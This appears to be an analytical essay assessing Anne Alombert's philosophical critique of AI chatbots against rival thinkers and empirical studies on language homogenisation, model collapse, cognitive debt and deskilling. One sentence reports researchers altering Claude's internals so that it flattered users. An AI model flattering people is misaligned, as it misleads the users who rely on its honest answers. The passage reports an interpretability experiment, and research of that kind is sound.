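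Alombert compared AI with medicines, which makers must study for side effects before selling them widely. She asked why digital companies don't have to do the same, and pointed to the harm she thinks commercial social networks have done to attention and mental health. The comparison makes her seem less hostile to technology, since few people think drug regulators are hostile to medicine. But regulators also ask whether a drug works, and they approve many drugs with unpleasant side effects because the benefits outweigh them. Alombert mentioned only the side effects. A trial of a chatbot for teenagers would also have to count the lonely teenagers it helped.

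### Luddites and the writers who want no AI at all

Alombert's demands seem milder than those of some other French critics. In June 2025 Franck Cochoy, a sociologist of marketing in Toulouse, published "Pour l'antiluddisme" ("For anti-Luddism") on the website AOC. The Luddites were English textile workers who broke machines in the 1810s. According to his opponent Nicolas Bonanni, Cochoy argued that refusing to credit AI with human-like intelligence is a prejudice comparable to racism or sexism, and that democracies should welcome intelligent machines openly but carefully.

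In September, Bonanni (2025) answered with a long and rude open letter, *Les êtres humains sont-ils des machines comme les autres ?*. He argued that machines calculate without understanding, and that calling them intelligent lowers humans to the level of machines. He defended Luddism as a condition of equality and recommended boycotting AI and obstructing new data centres. He also suggested that people might, on good days, throw cream pies at AI's promoters. Bonanni names neither Alombert nor Stiegler, and nothing in his account of Cochoy's article suggests that the article was about Alombert.

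Alombert shares Bonanni's worry about what happens to people who compare themselves with computers, but she doesn't share his view that humans and machines are entirely separate kinds of thing. He would probably dislike her claim that human intelligence has always been artificial, since he blames the influence of the sociologist Bruno Latour for making it fashionable to mix people and objects. He also mocks academics who never reject AI "in itself" and merely "question" some of its uses. Alombert asks for much more than such questioning, but she doesn't ask people to give up AI.

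Pièces et main d'œuvre's *À propos de l'intelligence artificielle* goes further. This anti-industrial group introduces an essay by a physicist who teaches in a secondary school, and declares that AI makes its users irremediably stupid. Alombert, by contrast, thinks that different technology could reverse what she calls "artificial stupidity". The physicist insists that "for or against AI?" is a legitimate question, and that people who discuss only how to apply it have deserted before the battle. He accuses supposed moderates of making AI acceptable by promoting "ethical" versions, and thinks a moratorium would solve nothing. He criticises types of people here rather than named philosophers. Alombert's remarks on alignment partly meet his demand, because she would let the public reject a particular product.

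A speaker for Le Chiffon, an anti-industrial newspaper, similarly attacked the "impostors" of technocriticism whom universities put on the market of ideas, again without naming them. None of these critics can be shown to have meant Alombert, though it is easy to imagine them including a university philosopher who advised the government on digital policy. *La sommation technologique* (Regnauld, 2026) continues the argument over what criticism of technology should be, with one chapter on "trouble" in technocriticism and another in favour of "technical democracy".

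The published complaint that Stiegler himself was too accommodating comes from the left, not from opponents of industry. Manche (2021), in *The problem is proletarianisation, not capitalism*, criticised his plan for a "contributive economy" for targeting the loss of knowledge and skill rather than capitalism. Stiegler had said in one of his last interviews that he wanted to put down capitalism for good, "or to do something else in the meanwhile". A similar objection might apply to Alombert, whose common fund would depend on AI companies continuing to make money.

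## Disputes over what language models do to language and thought

Alombert's case against chatbots rests partly on who owns them and partly on claims about how language models work and what happens to people who use them. These claims are easier to check than her politics. Philippe Lemoine pressed her hardest on them when he asked her about the weather, in the conversation that Alombert and colleagues published in June 2026.

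### Lemoine's weather objection

Alombert had just used Simondon's example of the pocket calculator to argue that nobody should judge a machine by its results without studying what goes on inside it.

Lemoine asked how this differed from modelling in general. A meteorologist who forecasts rain for two o'clock tomorrow doesn't claim to know every physical law involved, but if it rains at two, people accept that meteorology is a science. Lemoine asked why they should judge a model of language differently.

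Alombert accepted that linguists can formalise grammar and that engineers can build systems that predict likely sequences of signs, but she objected to saying that such systems "speak". People could talk long before anyone modelled language, and they don't use the models to talk, just as storms occurred before meteorology existed.

That is right about storms, since a simulated storm makes nobody wet, but a calculator that works in binary does add. Alombert's two examples therefore support different conclusions, and whether her point applies to language models depends largely on whether talking is more like raining or adding. She thinks a speaker has to draw on memories and imagine a listener, which makes talking more like raining. Someone who only wants a question answered may think it is more like adding.

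Alombert read Alan Turing's 1950 paper on the "imitation game" in the same spirit. She pointed out that the computer in Turing's game takes the place of a man pretending to be a woman, so it imitates an imitator. She concluded that Turing was predicting machines that deceive rather than machines that think. She also noted that, for Turing, calling a machine a thinker would require a change in what people mean by "think". That is roughly correct, but Turing expected this change by the end of the twentieth century and didn't seem to mind it.

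Lemoine asked again how predicting thunder after a hot day differs from predicting that "ce n'est pas la même" ("it's not the same") will end with "chose" ("thing"). Alombert replied that predictions of language are performative, as with autocomplete.

Suppose a hundred people type those words, and eighty of them intend to write "chose". The other twenty intend another word, perhaps "chanson" (song) or "histoire" (story). The phone suggests "chose" to all hundred, and five of the twenty accept it because it is quicker and close enough. Eighty-five messages now contain "chose", and a keyboard that learns from them will give the word a higher probability, so its predictions, unlike a weather forecast, affect what they predict.

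This is a good reply to Lemoine, but it concerns effects on users, not whether the software understands anything. A human editor who offered the same word to the same hundred people would have the same effect. A rumour that a bank will collapse can also cause the collapse, although a rumour has no understanding. A reader could therefore accept Alombert's account of autocomplete and still think that language models talk.

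*AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2025) provides some experimental support for the effect. In the experiment, 118 people in India and the United States wrote about their own cultures, with and without AI suggestions. The suggestions moved the Indian participants towards Western styles of writing. This is close to what Alombert predicted, although the experiment doesn't show whether the habit lasts once the suggestions stop.

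### Giraud's competing view

Thibaut Giraud, a philosopher known on YouTube as "Monsieur Phi", defends nearly the opposite position in *La Parole aux machines* (2025). (He is not Gaël Giraud, Alombert's co-author.) He begins by arguing that humans have lost their monopoly on language. Gautier Anselin reviewed the book in *Robots parleurs* (2026), for the website that had published Alombert's February 2025 essay. Anselin names the philosopher Raphaël Enthoven and the engineer Luc Julia as Giraud's main targets and doesn't mention Alombert, so it seems best to treat the book as a competing view, not a reply to her.

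Giraud accepts that a language model calculates the probability of the next word, but he thinks critics who stop there miss that models seem to build internal representations of what they discuss. His clearest example is a model trained on written records of chess games. Researchers found that the activity of some of its artificial neurons varied with whether a piece stood on a particular square. When they altered that activity, the model's next moves changed as they should if the piece were gone. Anthropic's researchers altered patterns inside a version of Claude and made it flatter its users or constantly mention the Golden Gate Bridge.

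The chess experiment is a problem for Alombert because it does what Simondon asked for and looks inside the machine. If the researchers had only found a correlation, the pattern might have been idle, but changing it changed the play. It also weakens a remark that Verdier made to her, that these models have no idea a real world exists and couldn't tell you where your keys are. The chess model had worked out a board that nobody had shown it. (A stranger couldn't tell you where your keys are either.)

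It doesn't show that the model interprets chess in Alombert's sense. A chessboard is also much more clearly defined than most things people write about, and a network's representation of a square is easier to find than its representation of grief would be.

Giraud's broader case rests on functionalism, the theory that what makes something a belief or a desire is the role it plays, whatever it is made of. Anselin likes the book but has doubts about this part. Giraud calls models simulators rather than agents, yet credits them with some autonomy over their values, which Anselin finds too anthropomorphic. Anselin also regrets that Giraud leaves out philosophers such as Michel Bitbol, who tie thinking to having a living body. He concludes that machines now rival people at speaking if that only means producing coherent text in conversation, but that this is less clear if speaking requires intention,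 lived experience and a place in social practices.

Alombert would insist on the second meaning, so she and Giraud are partly disagreeing about a word. But Giraud also complains that defenders of human uniqueness say a machine will never do some task and then, once it does, fall back on a difference that nobody can specify. Alombert has made at least one claim specific enough to face this objection.

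### Do algorithms always predict what is most probable?

Alombert also uses the word "always" in the February 2025 essay, where she bases the claim on averages of past data and concludes that algorithms do not generate anything new.

Giuseppe Longo, a contributor to the AI volume Alombert co-edited, explains why "always" is wrong in *La créativité du vivant face à l'émergence des corrélations*. The simplest way to generate text, he writes, is to choose the most probable word or fragment at every step. But the same question then gets the same answer every time, so developers added chance. With "top-k" sampling, the software picks at random among a fixed number of the most likely options. With "top-p" sampling, it picks from a group of likely options whose combined probability passes a threshold.

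Longo gives the example of the unfinished sentence "Marie's favourite dish is", which is more likely to end with "pizza" than "wood". If "couscous" is the second most likely word and the software chooses between the top two, it will sometimes write "couscous" but never "wood". Alombert's claim is therefore partly right, because these methods exclude the least likely options, but they don't always return the most likely one.

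A language model's probabilities depend on the prompt, so the most likely response to a request for a sonnet about blocked drains is a fairly unusual text. After the initial training, developers also reward some kinds of answer over others, so a chatbot's most likely answer needn't be the most common one on the internet. In her July 2025 article, Alombert attributes the political differences between ChatGPT and Elon Musk's Grok partly to this later training. That explanation fits poorly with her description of their output as average.

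Longo agrees with Alombert that the machines aren't creative, but he has a better argument. He compares their output to hurricanes, which are unpredictable and never take quite the same shape twice, though nobody calls them creative. A jazz singer who changes a few notes of a standard takes a risk in front of an audience, and Longo thinks this sense of risk shapes the invention. He can therefore admit that the machines produce unforeseen things, which Alombert's argument rules out.

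### The test of new theorems

Alombert includes new theorems among the singular departures that keep culture alive. Longo goes further, saying that every new proof requires new concepts. He adds that language models cannot produce proofs by contradiction, which assume the opposite of a claim and derive an absurdity from it. The mathematics of autumn 2026 is a fair test of these claims, though nobody appears to have raised it in print against either of them.

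In October, Alman and Vassilevska Williams published *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, on two basic problems in computer science. 3SUM is the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero, and APSP is the problem of finding the shortest route between every pair of points in a network. Researchers had widely assumed that the time needed must grow roughly as the square of the input for 3SUM and as the cube of the number of points for APSP. The paper refutes both assumptions by lowering the exponents very slightly, to 1.9992 and 2.9995. Vassilevska Williams explained in a note on the write-up that an internal Anthropic model had produced the proof, which she and Alman then simplified and strengthened.

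In November, the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which limits how far quantum computers can outdo ordinary ones on most random inputs. According to The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (November 2026), a system running an unreleased Anthropic model found the proof on the third day of its run. Scott Aaronson wrote that month in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* that the proof-checking software Lean had certified the proof and that human experts had understood it.

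The October result is especially awkward for Alombert because it shows that her claim that these systems do not generate novelty is false. Much of the existing literature took the two assumptions for granted, so a system that could only repeat the majority view would have repeated them. She can also no longer use new theorems as an example of something only people produce. Longo must accept either that machines now invent concepts or that he was wrong to say every new proof needs new ones.

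Alombert could answer that people posed these problems and wrote the mathematics the models learned from. Longo similarly says that machine output has meaning only because meaningful human writing lies behind it. But human mathematicians also learn from other people's work and solve problems that others have set. Alombert was also worried about whether culture would keep changing, and these theorems help it change, however the machine arrived at them. If she replied that the theorems lack some human quality, she would be making the retreat that Giraud complains about.

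None of this refutes Alombert's claim that chatbots make large numbers of people write alike. A research team can let a system work for days and check what it finds, but someone who needs a wedding speech soon will probably accept the second draft. The same model could therefore find a very unlikely proof and still make many people's wedding speeches more similar.

### Uniform writing and recycled text

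The evidence on uniformity is more favorable to Alombert. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) gave some writers story ideas from an AI. Readers rated the resulting stories as more creative on average, but the stories also resembled each other more. Users might never notice this loss of variety because their own stories benefit from the AI's ideas.

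*PAUSE* (2026), a paper about a tool that helps people reflect on their use of AI, describes two similar findings. In a 2024 study, novice designers who used the image generator Midjourney produced less varied designs than those who used image search or no aid, and they often copied details from the AI's pictures. In a 2023 experiment, AI-drafted email replies were more polished and more uniformly positive, but recipients trusted the sender less if they suspected that an AI had helped.

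Alombert goes well beyond this evidence in her July 2025 article. She cites studies suggesting that scientists who use ChatGPT to help draft papers start to use words typical of its output more often. Drawing on the linguist Émile Benveniste's view that the categories of a language condition the categories of thought, she concludes that everyone will end up writing, speaking and thinking like ChatGPT or one of its rivals. But a biologist can pick up the word "delve" from a chatbot without adopting a theory of biology from it. Many of the texts people now delegate to chatbots, such as covering letters, were also already fairly uniform.

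Alombert argues that the uniformity will get worse as models learn from text that other models wrote. She cites *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, a 2024 paper in *Nature* by Shumailov and colleagues, who trained a series of language models, each on the output of the one before. Quality fell from one generation to the next, and the unusual material tended to disappear first, which fits her fear about lost singularities well.

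However, the decline was much smaller when the researchers kept a tenth of the original human text in each round. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser et al., 2024) found that models avoided collapse when generated text was added to the human text instead of replacing it. Developers still have the old books and newspapers, and they can filter what they add. The danger is real for developers who collect new web pages carelessly, but the *Nature* paper doesn't show that models in general are bound to get worse.

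### The MIT study

Alombert relies on an experiment in *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025) as evidence that people lose abilities. In it, 54 people wrote essays while scalp sensors recorded their brains' electrical activity. A third used ChatGPT, a third used a search engine and a third had no tools. Each person kept the same condition for three sessions. Only eighteen did a fourth, in which those who had used ChatGPT wrote unaided and those who had written unaided used ChatGPT.

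The ChatGPT group showed the weakest connectivity, meaning signals from different parts of the brain were less closely coupled. They also felt the least ownership of their essays and struggled to quote what they had written minutes earlier. In the fourth session, the former ChatGPT users still showed reduced connectivity in some frequency bands. Kosmyna and colleagues called these effects "cognitive debt". *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) traces the debt metaphor to the programmer Ward Cunningham, who used it in 1992 for the later consequences of releasing immature code early. The term is milder than "proletarianisation" because people can pay off a debt.

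In July 2025, Alombert described the results in much stronger terms, writing that using ChatGPT causes "atrophie cérébrale" (wasting of the brain) and that a return to normal brain activity becomes very difficult. Her footnote cites a summary in the magazine *Le Grand Continent*, not the paper. The experiment didn't measure atrophy, and a single unaided session can't show how hard it is to recover. Kosmyna and Hauptmann (2025), in *FAQ for "Your Brain on ChatGPT"*, ask people not to describe the study in words such as "harm" or "brain damage", which they say do it a great disservice.

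By June 2026 Alombert was more careful. She told Lemoine and Verdier that the study might not be representative, "but all the same" it showed that people used to ChatGPT found it much harder to write by themselves. On the website for *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, the researchers also caution that they recruited from a few neighbouring institutions and tested one chatbot, and that their findings may apply only to essays in an educational setting.

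A more representative sample wouldn't fix the study's other problems. Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, calculated that a study with this design would need about 159 people for a 95% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. They also object that the researchers ran up to a thousand statistical tests on the brain data without making clear how they chose the tests or corrected for running so many. By the study's own way of counting connections, the ChatGPT group seemed more engaged than the group without tools in one frequency band.

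The fourth session matters most to Alombert because it is the only one that tests what happens when people stop using ChatGPT. It is also the weakest part of the study. The former ChatGPT users were writing unaided for the first time in the experiment, so lack of recent practice could explain some of the difference. Stanković and colleagues also found an inconsistency in the paper. According to the results section, the people who gave up ChatGPT quoted better than those who took it up, but according to the discussion, they quoted worse.

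Stanković and colleagues point out that people who used a search engine could quote their essays about as well as people with no tools. They take this as evidence against the idea that relying on tools builds up a debt, but it helps Alombert's case because it fits her preference for software that supports a search.

Other critics question how far the experiment's results apply to ordinary life. Researchers at Université Laval (2025) point out that people outside a laboratory can check ChatGPT's answers and combine them with other methods. Evangelista's *Débito cognitivo ou déficit metodológico?* (2026) criticizes the study's assumptions about knowledge as well as its technique.

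Alombert's own theory should have made her cautious as well. If people think with brains and tools together, the brain will naturally do less when a tool takes over some of the work. In Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?*, the reporter calls the main result unsurprising, and Alombert has more reason than most to agree. Lower brain activity during the task doesn't show that people have lost an ability. To test that, researchers have to take the tool away and see how well people do.

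### Better evidence on lost skills

*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) reports an experiment with nearly a thousand Turkish secondary-school students practising mathematics. Some used an ordinary chatbot, others used a version that offered hints instead of answers, and the rest had no chatbot. Both chatbot groups did better than the rest during practice. When the researchers took the tools away, students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than students who had never had one, while the version with hints largely avoided this harm. The experiment tested mathematics, not writing, but the result supports Alombert's view that design matters.

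Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, found something similar among programmers learning an unfamiliar software library. Those with an AI assistant understood the library less well afterwards and were not significantly faster on average. But those who used the assistant in ways that kept them thinking learned well. This result is closer to Labourdette's view that a user's intention matters, although participants chose how to use the assistant, and keener learners may have chosen better ways.

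Two weaker kinds of evidence support the same conclusion. *PAUSE* describes a 2026 analysis of 3.2 million interactions with a tutoring program over ten years. After ChatGPT's release, students spent much less time on problems that AI could easily solve, and they later did worse on supervised tests of what they remembered. Choudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Less, Trusting More*, surveyed students and suggested that delegation may weaken their skills and so lead to more delegation, but they didn't measure a decline. They also found that older students and those with more experience of AI weren't automatically more responsible users.

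Alombert also argues that people lose skills they already have, whereas most of these studies are about people who failed to learn something. The best evidence for such a loss comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help spot growths in the bowel. Before the AI was introduced, doctors found a growth in 28.4% of examinations. Afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of the examinations they did without it. The study was observational, so something else that changed at the same time may explain the fall, and the software recognised images rather than writing text. Testing experienced writers before and after several months with a chatbot would be a better check on Alombert's claim than any of these studies.
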